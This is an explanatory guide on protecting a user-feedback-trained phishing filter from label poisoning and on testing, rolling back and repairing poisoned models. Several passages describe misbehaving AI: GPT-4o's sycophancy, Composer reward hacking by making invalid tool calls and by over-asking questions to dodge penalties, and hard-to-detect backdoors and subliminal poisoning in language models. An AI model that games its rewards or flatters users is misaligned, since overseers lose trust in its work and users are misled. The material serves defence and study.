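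Trusted examples can also avoid this problem, because the proofs assume that the algorithm sees only what users submit. In the example with ten users, a reviewer who checks the two unusual values can tell whether they are honest. For the Welsh campaign, the operator can have a Welsh-speaking reviewer check one of the five reports. Once the reviewer confirms the label, it no longer depends on how many people reported the message, so the operator can exempt the example from the limits on accounts and use it to train all 1,001 models. The operator should keep the limits on campaigns and message size, because the attacker may have written the message.

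Meister and Valiant's method could in principle go further and recover a small group's judgements from a large mixed collection. Their example is a market survey that doesn't record which customers are students. By asking a few students about a small random selection of products, a company could work out what students think of nearly all of them, even if most of the other answers were hostile. A platform could use the same idea to learn what one community considers abusive, but it would still have to decide whose judgement applies when two communities disagree about a comment.

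## Testing a retrained model and undoing a bad one

Caps and voting limit the effect of false labels, but some false labels will still get into the training set. The operator therefore has to test each week's retrained filter, the candidate, before it handles anyone's mail. A cautious operator screens the new examples, tests the candidate on the trusted set, runs it in shadow beside the current filter, releases it to a small share of accounts, and then releases it to everybody. The first three steps can't hurt users, because the current filter still makes all the decisions.

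### Screening new examples

Nelson and colleagues followed their attacks on SpamBayes with two defences. One of them, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much damage each new message does to a filter that learns from it. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then counts how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong. It repeats this five times and rejects the new message if the average damage is large. The training set is small enough for one message to have a visible effect, whereas one among 200,000 would change almost nothing.

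Nelson and colleagues tested this defence on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Training on any of the attack messages reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A single cut-off therefore caught all the attack messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. The defence missed the focused attack, which targets one future message, because the 50 test messages usually contain nothing like that message and so don't reveal the damage.

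For the phishing filter, testing a week's 35,000 reported messages five times each would mean training at least 175,000 small filters. The operator could instead test labels in groups, for example by training with and without the labels from 50 accounts opened on the same day. It should measure the damage on the trusted set, because test messages drawn from the existing training data may already include poison. Even then, correct labels for a new kind of phishing can look harmful if the messages closely resemble legitimate ones, so a reviewer should check each rejected group before the operator deletes it.

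The other defence adjusts the thresholds. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as unsure in between. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all mail, but spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The defence trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and chooses new thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail. Under dictionary attacks, the adjusted filter never classified legitimate messages as spam and classified only a moderate number as unsure. But it classified almost all the spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set.

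Nelson and colleagues report results for this second defence only against dictionary attacks. It would probably fail against the focused attack too, because that attack raises the target's score and leaves the scores of most other mail unchanged. A threshold high enough to let the target through would also let through any spam with a similar score.

### Poison that survives screening

Reject On Negative Impact can catch only examples that do visible damage. Recent experiments with language models show that training data can be poisoned even when no single example looks wrong. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from another model's unrelated output. For example, a model trained on strings of random numbers from a model that prefers owls can come to prefer owls too. The effect nearly vanished when the two models came from different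 families, so it seemed unlikely to matter much outside the laboratory.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that restriction. They instructed Gemma-3-12B to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer requests from a public training set of 52,000 examples as briefly as possible. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns connected with the target. A second model read each remaining answer three times, and they discarded those in which it detected any favour towards the target. The surviving answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion, look harmless.

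The researchers trained other models on these answers, then asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on poisoned data that the researchers had first screened.

| Screening before training | Reagan | Catholicism | United Kingdom | Stalin |
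|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 80% | 64% | 50% | 33% |
| Remove what a model finds after reading a full description of the attack | 64% | 66% | 56% | 22% |
| Have another model rewrite every answer | 60% | 44% | 44% | 8% |

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences. The word-frequency filters and language-model judges found at most 6% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about the same share of clean ones. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a standard backdoor attack, so they weren't simply bad filters. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples, which no real defender would have, stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three targets.

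The phishing filter faces a smaller threat than the models in these experiments did. The attacker in the experiments wrote complete answers, while a user with a report button can only offer evidence for one of two labels. The poison also made up the whole training set in most of the tests, and its effect depended on its share of the data. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. For backdoors, by contrast, Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share hardly did. If Phantom Transfer needs a large share, caps on accounts and campaigns should work well against it. The researchers didn't formally test whether people could spot the poison.

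The attack matters more for an operator that trains its filter, or the language model that reviews its reports, on text that another model wrote. Screening such text can't show that it is safe, so the operator also has to examine the trained model. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

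Another risk is that a downloaded model may behave safely at release but become harmful after later training on innocent data, as Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*.

### Why a good overall score can hide targeted harm

After screening and retraining, the operator tests the candidate model on the trusted set. Bursztein calls such a set a golden dataset, a representative collection of attacks and normal content that a classifier must get right before launch. The test catches a model that has become worse overall, but it is much less sensitive to an attack on one firm's invoices.

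Suppose the trusted set contains 10,000 legitimate messages and the current filter wrongly blocks 1% of such mail. The expected number of errors is 100. Another random set of 10,000 messages would give a slightly different number, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

so anything from 90 to 110 errors is unremarkable. Now suppose that poisoning makes the candidate block every message from one supplier, whose mail is 0.1% of the total. The trusted set contains about 10 of these messages, so the candidate makes about 110 errors. The measured false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, which looks like chance, although the supplier can no longer reach any of its customers by email.

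Enlarging the trusted set makes an increase in errors easier to detect, but only slowly. The number of extra errors grows in proportion to the number of messages, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of messages, so the increase reaches two standard deviations at about 40,000 legitimate messages. At 500 a day, reviewers would need 80 days to label that many, even if they did nothing else.

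Counting errors separately for each slice, meaning a subset such as one sender, language or type of invoice, is far more effective. In the supplier's slice, the candidate gets all 10 messages wrong, compared with an expected 0.1 errors at the old rate. But the operator doesn't know in advance which slice an attacker will choose, and if it checks many, some will look bad by chance. At an error rate of 1%, about four of 1,000 slices of 10 messages each would contain two or more errors by chance. A slice with three or more errors would turn up in only about one in nine checks of all 1,000 slices, so three errors is a reasonable threshold for asking a reviewer to look.

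The trusted set also has to contain examples from each slice. It may include none of a small firm's mail, but the shadow run covers this gap because it uses live mail.

### Comparing the old and new filters message by message

During the shadow run, the operator looks at the messages that the two filters classify differently. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip and a change from wrong to right a positive flip. An update can improve overall accuracy and still contain many negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for easy-to-compute signals in language models' behaviour that would predict negative flips, and reports that none does so universally.

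The share of items on which two models disagree is called churn, and accuracy scores give little information about it. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They may disagree on only 1% of items, if the second corrects some of the first one's errors and adds none, or on as many as 19%, if they never get the same item wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. In the supplier example, the old filter makes 100 errors on legitimate messages and the candidate makes 110, so they disagree on between 10 and 210 of those messages.

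If the filters share 60 errors, they disagree on 90 messages. Ten of those are from the same supplier, and all ten changed from "deliver" to "block". A reviewer who reads the 90 messages will probably notice this, although the error totals of 100 and 110 gave no reason for concern.

Some churn is normal. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of models on different random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine datasets, the two models in a pair differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. These datasets were small, with 304 to 4,658 training examples, and the models had error rates of about 13% to 28%. A filter that misclassifies about 1% of legitimate mail can't vary nearly as much, and most of its training data stay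 the same from week to week.

The operator can measure its normal churn by training several filters on resamples of data it trusts. This also shows which messages are unstable. An unusual invoice that half of these filters block may well flip in an ordinary week. But a reviewer should see a message early if all of these filters deliver it and the candidate blocks it. Prastalo and Jablonka also found that averaging several models trained on different resamples cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. This requires training and running several models, but it leaves fewer accidental differences to review.

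Reviewers need to check only the messages that the old filter and the candidate label differently. As Balachandran (2026) explains in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, a message that both models label the same way adds nothing to the difference between their error rates, whatever the right label is. The change in error rate therefore can't exceed the churn, which is the share of messages on which the models disagree. If the filters disagree on 0.3% of mail, the candidate's error rate is at most 0.3 percentage points higher than the old filter's, and the operator knows this without labelling anything. When churn is too high for this limit to justify approval, reviewers label a random sample of the disagreements. In tests on 785 pairs of old and new models, the method approved 56% of harmless updates without any labels. Where it did need labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 when reviewers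 labelled a random sample of all messages.

This is a large saving, but an operator who used the method carelessly would approve the poisoned candidate. An operator who tolerates an increase of 0.5 points would accept churn of 0.3% without any labels, and blocking all the supplier's mail adds only 0.1 points. Balachandran's method can also evaluate the candidate separately on each slice, and those are the results that matter for targeted attacks.

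Suppose a shadow run covers 10 million messages and the old and new filters disagree about 10,000 of them. Reviewers can't read them all, so software groups them by sender, link address, language and direction of change. Normal retraining tends to change decisions in both directions, so a group of 40 invoices that all moved from "deliver" to "block" is suspicious. It isn't proof, though, because near-identical messages tend to change together in any retraining. One reviewer can usually judge the group by reading a few messages.

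A patient attacker can keep each week's changes small. If poisoning raises the score of a rival's invoices by 0.02 a week, a comparison with last week's filter may show no changed decisions, but after ten weeks the score will have risen by 0.2. The operator should therefore also compare each candidate with a filter from several months ago. These comparisons can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared in anyone's mail.

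### Releasing to a small share of accounts

Next, the candidate makes real decisions for a randomly chosen 1% of accounts, or 10,000 people. This limits the harm from faults that the shadow run can't show, such as slow responses under load or a failure in the program that moves blocked mail. It also shows how people react, which a shadow run can't do because nobody sees its decisions.

The group is too small to reveal subtle faults quickly. On an ordinary day its members would file about 10 "wrongly blocked" reports, give or take 3. A candidate that doubled this number would stand out within a day or so. A 20% increase would take about ten days to reach two standard deviations, and the operator would have retrained the filter again by then.

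Reports are also a poor basis for an automatic decision at this stage. About two of the attacker's 200 accounts would fall into the group, and those two could double the number of complaints by each filing five false reports a day. If the operator withdrew every candidate that doubled complaints, the attacker could keep an old filter in service indefinitely. A second random group that stays on the old filter gives a fairer comparison, since it should contain about as many hostile accounts. But attackers can sometimes work out which filter an account has by sending it test messages. It is safer to have reviewers check a random sample of decisions from both groups, and to use reports to find messages that need review.

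### A bad update made from honest feedback

A feedback system can produce a bad model without being attacked. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

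OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers that are rated highly. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the votes from the effects of other changes, such as those involving memory and fresher data.

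The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which measure qualities such as mathematics, coding and personality on fixed sets of questions. An A/B test, which gave the new model to a small group of users, suggested that people liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update.

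The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of data also used in training. A model trained to get thumbs-up votes will tend to do well in such a test, whether or not its answers are better. A phishing filter tested on user reports has the same problem, although at OpenAI the bias came from honest users who liked being agreed with.

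OpenAI monitored the release for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Having an earlier version ready made recovery fairly fast, but hundreds of millions of people could have used the faulty one in the meantime.

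Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early and comment on them, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Like the testers who felt uneasy, someone reviewing a phishing filter might find something odd among the changed decisions but be unable to show a higher error rate. After April 2025, it would be hard to defend releasing the candidate without investigating what the reviewer found.

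### Keeping the records that recovery needs

When an operator releases a bad filter, they need to find the data that caused the fault and rebuild the filter without it. The link from each label to its reports and accounts, described earlier, shows which labels are suspect but not which filters were trained on them.

For each released filter, the operator should therefore store read-only copies of the exact training examples, their weights, the training program and settings, and the threshold. In the running example, new messages replace the oldest ones every week, so without these copies the training set behind a two-month-old filter would no longer exist. Keeping them means holding people's mail for longer. A sensible compromise is to set a retention period and accept that recovery can't reach further back.

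With these records, an engineer can trace one false label to 12 accounts, and those accounts to 90 other labels. The list of training examples then shows which weekly filters were trained on these labels. A restore may fail if nobody has practised it. Bursztein advises operators to prepare and test a procedure for such incidents, including a list of whom to call and controls that delay or halt processing while engineers investigate.

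### Why going back to the old model isn't enough

Restoring last week's filter stops the immediate harm, but the poisoned data remain in the training set, so the next retraining produces another poisoned filter.

Suppose that messages stay in the training set for six weeks and that each of the attacker's 200 accounts has added one false label a week for the last six. The newest filter was trained on 1,200 false labels. The operator notices the fault, suspends the accounts and goes back to the previous week's filter, which may be only slightly better because it was trained on 1,000 false labels. A week later, the program retrains on a set that still contains 1,000 false labels, because only the oldest 200 have dropped out. If the operator does nothing else, the number falls by 200 a week and reaches zero at the sixth retraining.

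A filter trained before the attack began would be more than six weeks old and would miss much recent phishing. The operator should therefore restore an older version only as a stopgap, stop the weekly retraining, remove or recheck the suspect labels, and train a new filter from scratch. The new filter has to pass the same tests as any other candidate, along with new tests built from the messages involved in the attack.

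Retraining works only as well as the search for bad labels. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training images in collections of pictures and medical scans. In one attack, they added a small white pattern to images and gave them all the same false label. The harmful effect remained even when they removed 80% of the manipulated data, as if a developer had found only that much, and retrained from scratch. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the trigger again from the poisoned data left behind. This agrees with the finding that a few hundred examples can create a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set.

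A developer who has found some of the poisoned images can use them to search for the rest. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes a procedure that finds what the known poisoned images have in common inside the model, scores all the other training images for the same pattern, and removes the highest-scoring ones before retraining. One version assumes that the developer knows how many images are poisoned and flags 1.5 times that number, or 675 of 45,000 images.

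The phishing filter's operator could also delete more labels than it expects to be false. Deleting 2,000 doubtful labels from a set of 200,000 removes only 1% of the data, while rechecking them would take reviewers four full days. But the doubtful labels may cover most of the filter's training examples of a rare kind of message, such as phishing in Welsh. Reviewers should recheck those labels, and the operator can delete the rest.

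### What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Retraining a large model from scratch can be very expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) defines approximate unlearning as modifying a trained model so that it resembles one that never saw certain examples, at a much lower cost than retraining from scratch. An operator might hope to remove an attacker's labels this way in a few minutes.

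*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods. None removed every kind of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

The results depended on the attack. In one experiment, 1,250 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 reduced a model's accuracy on ordinary test images to 69.6%. The simplest method, which continues training on only the clean examples, raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But the same method typically failed against targeted attacks, which make a model misclassify a few chosen items. The model's overall accuracy still looked fine, so an operator who checked only that would think the repair had worked. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the bad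 examples, did better on targeted poison in images, but in the first experiment it reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean examples don't counteract. Their tests on simple models support both ideas. This would explain why more training on clean data doesn't remove a targeted fault. Honest feedback about other matters doesn't weaken the fault for much the same reason.

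Unlearning works somewhat better when only the labels are false. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that unlearning flipped labels reduced their effect, although no method removed it completely. Some newer methods don't need a complete list of the poisoned examples. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Goel and colleagues tested, weakens the parts of a model that matter most to the known bad examples. It removed the white-pattern backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the manipulated images, but it significantly reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the attack had swapped the labels of two classes. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. In *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), Mozafari, Wani and colleagues report that their method, which needs only a small set of examples with the same type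 of corruption, nearly eliminates backdoors and recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

Unlearning methods are most useful when a model is impractical to retrain or its training data no longer exist. Neither is true of a filter that already retrains every week on 200,000 messages, so its operator has little reason to accept an approximate repair. Like restoring the old model, unlearning also leaves the false labels in the data for the next retraining.

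Even a clean retraining doesn't undo all of the attack's effects. Accounts may have gained trust because the poisoned filter's scores helped confirm their reports, and engineers may have adjusted the threshold to suit the faulty model, so the operator has to recalculate the trust scores and the threshold. The operator can also run the repaired filter over mail that the poisoned one blocked and deliver the legitimate messages with a note about the delay. A supplier whose invoices went missing for two weeks may care more about that delivery than about the repair.

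## Choosing how fast reports take effect

The operator in the running example retrains its filter weekly, but it could also act on reports within minutes. The longer it waits for evidence, the more people a real attack reaches. But acting on less evidence makes it easier to block someone else's mail with false reports.

### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose a fraction r of the people who receive a phishing message report it, and the system blocks the message after k reports. On average, about k/r people receive the message before the system blocks it. An attacker who wants to block a harmless message needs k accounts.

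The table shows this calculation for r = 1%. Its damage estimate uses figures from *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). *Sunrise to Sunset* cites earlier research in which 5% to 8% of people clicked on mass phishing, and reports that at least 7.42% of visitors to phishing pages later suffered fraud. The table uses an assumed click rate of 6% of recipients.

| Reports needed (k) | People exposed first | Likely fraud victims | Can the attacker's 200 accounts block a harmless message? |
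|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2 | Yes, using 5 of them |
| 50 | 5,000 | 22 | Yes, using 50 of them |
| 201 | 20,100 | 90 | No |

Only the last threshold is out of the attacker's reach, and it exposes 40 times as many people as the first.

The model is only illustrative. The number of people exposed varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √k/r, or about 220 people when k = 5. The model also assumes that people report a message the moment it arrives. If a campaign sends 100 messages a minute and people take half an hour to report them, another 3,000 people receive the message whatever the threshold. Lowering k from 50 to 5 then reduces exposure from 8,000 to 3,500, a much smaller proportional reduction than the table suggests. The operator can offset some of the delay's effect by removing delivered copies that nobody has opened yet.

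A fixed threshold can also block harmless mail when there is no attacker. If one recipient in 10,000 mistakes a bank's genuine notice for phishing, a notice to 100,000 customers will get ten reports. The operator can avoid this by also requiring reports from a minimum share of recipients. With a minimum of 0.5%, blocking the bank's notice would take 500 reports, more than the attacker's accounts could supply. A minimum share doesn't help a small firm that writes to 100 customers, because five false reports would be 5%.

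The small firm has some protection if the system blocks only copies of the reported message. Zheleva and colleagues point out that malicious users could get personal mail blocked only by reporting the same message or a very similar one. They consider this very unlikely and think mailing lists are more exposed. An attacker can join a mailing list with many accounts, but to get a private invoice blocked, they would have to imitate it closely enough for the system to treat the two as the same message.

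### Most campaigns are small and short

High thresholds also miss most phishing campaigns, which are too small to reach them. In *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) examined 406,002 phishing campaigns against Gmail users over about five months and found that 91% sent fewer than 1,000 emails and 99.9% sent fewer than 10,000. If 1% of recipients report, a campaign of 1,000 emails produces about ten reports, so a threshold of 50 would miss more than nine campaigns in ten, and a threshold of 201 would miss nearly all of them.

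Counting campaigns exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the largest tenth of them sent 76% of the phishing emails. But the study tracked only campaigns that reached at least 50 people in a week. *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019) reports that many campaigns against Gmail users target only a few dozen people. If 40 people receive a message and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 67% chance that nobody does.

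*Phishing emails*, a press account of Google's findings, reports that the average bulk campaign lasts 13 hours and the smallest targeted ones last seven minutes. A reporting system is unlikely to act within seven minutes, but acting later can still protect recipients who haven't opened the message.

Oest and colleagues measured the effect of delay by tracking visits to phishing pages that imitated a large financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Security companies and other defenders detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. About 38% of the visits came after detection, so acting immediately on detection could have prevented at most that share. Preventing the rest would have required earlier detection, which prompt user reports might provide. The study covered only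 pages that loaded material from the company's own site or sent victims back to it, so the proportions may differ for other kinds of phishing.

By these figures, weekly retraining comes too late to stop most reported campaigns. It mainly helps against later, similar campaigns.

### Improving both sides of the trade-off

The operator can reduce exposure without making attacks cheaper. Let B be the amount it wants an attack to cost, c the price of an account, and wₐ and wₕ the average weights of an attacker's report and an honest one. An attacker who spends B can buy B/c accounts, whose reports have a total weight of (B/c) × wₐ. If the threshold is just above that total, then

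people exposed ≈ (B/c) × (wₐ/wₕ) / r

If an attacker spends a fixed B = $400 on accounts costing c = $2 each, all reports have equal weight, and the reporting rate is r = 1%, about 20,000 people are exposed. Doubling the reporting rate halves this to 10,000. Also doubling the price of an account halves it again to 5,000, and giving honest reports four times the weight of the attacker's reduces it to 1,250.

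The reporting rate could be much higher. In the company that Lain and colleagues studied, employees who often used computers reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails they received, compared with about 10% for those who used computers infrequently and about 8% for those who used specialised software. If users reported 10% of phishing emails, even a threshold of 201 reports would expose only about 2,000 people. Users of a free webmail service have less reason to report than employees do, so the operator shouldn't expect to match these rates.

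Telling people when their reports were right may help. Lain and colleagues found that employees who received such feedback went on to report more. However, the group without positive feedback included employees who had reported only harmless mail, so the two groups may also have differed in skill. Encouraging people to report anything doubtful also brings in more mistaken reports, which reviewers or software have to sort.

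Weighting helps only while honest reporters have better records than the attacker's accounts. An attacker who builds up full trust can reverse the advantage. If the attacker's reports have a weight of 1 and honest reports average 0.5, the operator has to expose 40,000 people, twice as many as without weighting, to keep the cost of an attack at $400.

### Acting at two speeds

An operator can act quickly on a single message while changing the model slowly. Zheleva and colleagues call these reactive and predictive filtering. A reactive filter tracks one campaign and assumes it will continue in a similar form for a while. A predictive filter, such as the phishing classifier, learns what phishing generally looks like. They note that a classifier trained on a large collection may need many new examples before it changes, and that the messages in one campaign may be too alike to change it quickly.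 Faster retraining therefore wouldn't fully replace the reactive filter.

In the phishing filter, the fast path might work like this:

1. When trusted reports about a message add up to 5 units, the system puts a warning on every copy and moves the case to the front of the review queue.
2. At 20 units, it also holds copies that it hasn't yet delivered.
3. Both measures expire after four hours unless a reviewer confirms that the message is phishing.
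4. If the reviewer confirms it, the system blocks the message and adds it to the next training set. If the reviewer rejects the reports, the system delivers the held copies and ignores further reports about that message.
5. If nobody reviews the case in time, the measures end and the message gets no label.

Warnings are useful because they can prevent many losses and do little harm when they are wrong. Lain and colleagues showed some employees a short warning on simulated phishing emails, others a detailed warning, and a control group no warning. The control group took the dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,994 times, compared with 998 times for the group with short warnings and 893 for the group with detailed ones. Warnings may be less effective on real mail. The company put them only on the simulations, so some employees may have learned that a warning always meant the email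 was dangerous.

The fast path suits copies of a mass-mailed message, malicious links and malicious attachments, where the system can identify exactly which items an action will affect. Slow retraining suits patterns that no single message shows, such as a new style of fake invoice. It also suits disputed cases, because reviewers have time to settle them.

Matching messages more broadly on the fast path stops a campaign sooner but is more likely to catch harmless mail. The ACM Queue article on Cloudmark rates a fingerprint by how many variants of one spam message it matches and how often it also matches legitimate mail. Cloudmark used six fingerprinting methods at once. The phishing filter could use a broad match for warnings and a narrow one for holds.

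### How attackers use the gap between the speeds

The fast path limits the damage from each message but not from the whole campaign. A phisher who rewords a message after every 500 deliveries stays around the warning threshold of 5 units, even if every reporter has full trust. A hundred versions would reach 50,000 people before the next retraining. Bursztein and Oliveira report that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocked each day were previously unseen variations. After confirming that one version is phishing, a reviewer can also block anything the versions share, such as the site their links lead to. The operator can also retrain early on labels that reviewers have confirmed, as long as the new model passes the usual release checks.

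Someone who wants to block a rival's mail can exploit the expiry rule instead. If the attacker's 200 accounts all have full trust, the attacker can split them into ten groups of 20. When one group's hold expires, the next group reports the message again, so ten four-hour holds would delay an invoice by 40 hours. This works only if nobody reviews the case. A reviewer who rejects the first hold ends the attack within four hours and identifies 20 of the accounts.

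An attacker can also delay that review by flooding the queue. Holds on real phishing then expire too, and the messages go out. The operator should therefore reserve some of the 500 daily reviews for holds that are about to expire, and keep reviewers on duty at weekends. If that isn't possible, the operator can extend a hold when new reports arrive from unconnected accounts with good records.

A provisional decision may also have permanent effects. If the labelling process counts every hold as a confirmed attack, 20 accounts can put a false label into the training set, even though the hold lasts only four hours. Trust scores have the same problem, because honest users who contradict a mistaken block lose trust. Zheleva and colleagues suggest limiting how long such penalties can apply. The phishing filter could avoid these penalties by changing trust scores only after a reviewer has decided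 the case.

### Retraining on user behaviour every five hours

Some companies retrain the model itself at a speed that most operators would reserve for the fast path. Cursor makes a programming tool with a built-in model called Composer, which writes and edits code. The company described its process in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). RL is reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which OpenAI used its users' votes.

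Cursor updates Composer, which is not a classifier, using opinions it infers from users' behavior instead of from reports. Software in the programming tool records how people respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions. It converts the responses into rewards and uses them to calculate how to change the model's weights. It then runs the new version on tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions.

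Jackson and colleagues work so fast because their method performs best when the data come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it is useful. The rewards are also noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. A service with few users couldn't collect enough in five hours.

Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

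| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures are also weaker evidence, because the tests may have partly measured what the training had rewarded. Daily Dose of Data Science gives kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of the signals that Cursor turns into rewards. OpenAI had the same problem with thumbs-up votes.

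Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. In one case, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid being penalized for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

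In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Asking is often right, but the reward never discouraged asking too much, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

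A phishing filter could develop a similar fault if it can mark messages as "unsure" and the operator trains it only on complaints about messages it delivered or blocked. Marking more messages as unsure would then reduce recorded errors without making anyone safer. The operator can prevent this by including unsure messages in its audits and tracking their share.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but harder to hide, because users trying to get work done will notice it, so each attempt is in effect a bug report. This is only partly convincing, because in both cases the flaw lay in how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards, and more feedback of the same kind would have made the problem worse. Cursor caught the second problem by tracking a figure that wasn't part of the reward.

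Their account doesn't discuss users who deliberately send false signals. An attacker probably has less to gain from making a coding assistant worse for everyone than from getting phishing messages delivered, but could profit from making the assistant write a particular security flaw. Experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can teach a model to do this. With a five-hour cycle, an operator that took two days to find the problem, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic model, might already have released nine more versions, each trained from the last.

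### Adapting a detector from one example

Rapid Response reaches a similar speed with a different method. It updates classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it because attackers had often broken new defences within hours of their release. They tried to block each new kind of jailbreak soon after it appeared, rather than build a detector that nobody could fool.

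The method starts with an observed, successful jailbreak. A language model writes many variations of it aimed at other harmful requests, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. They then train the detector on the variations and on ordinary harmless requests.

The researchers tested five versions of this approach against six kinds of jailbreak, using three language models of the time. The best version retrained the detector itself. After training on one example of each kind, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and that of modified attacks not used in training by 93.6%. Without proliferation, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with 1.3% when the researchers made 1,000 attempts to generate variations of each example.

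The retrained detector refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This may be partly because the harmless training and test requests came from the same public collection, which the original detector had probably never seen. The modified attacks were also fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew about the method might design new attacks to get around it.

They also say that the method depends on finding new jailbreaks promptly and suits low-stakes failures, where the operator can repair the detector before much harm builds up. The method may be inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause serious harm. Similarly, with phishing, it may be tolerable for a few people to click on a fake survey before the system reacts, but not for one employee to pay a $1 million fake invoice.

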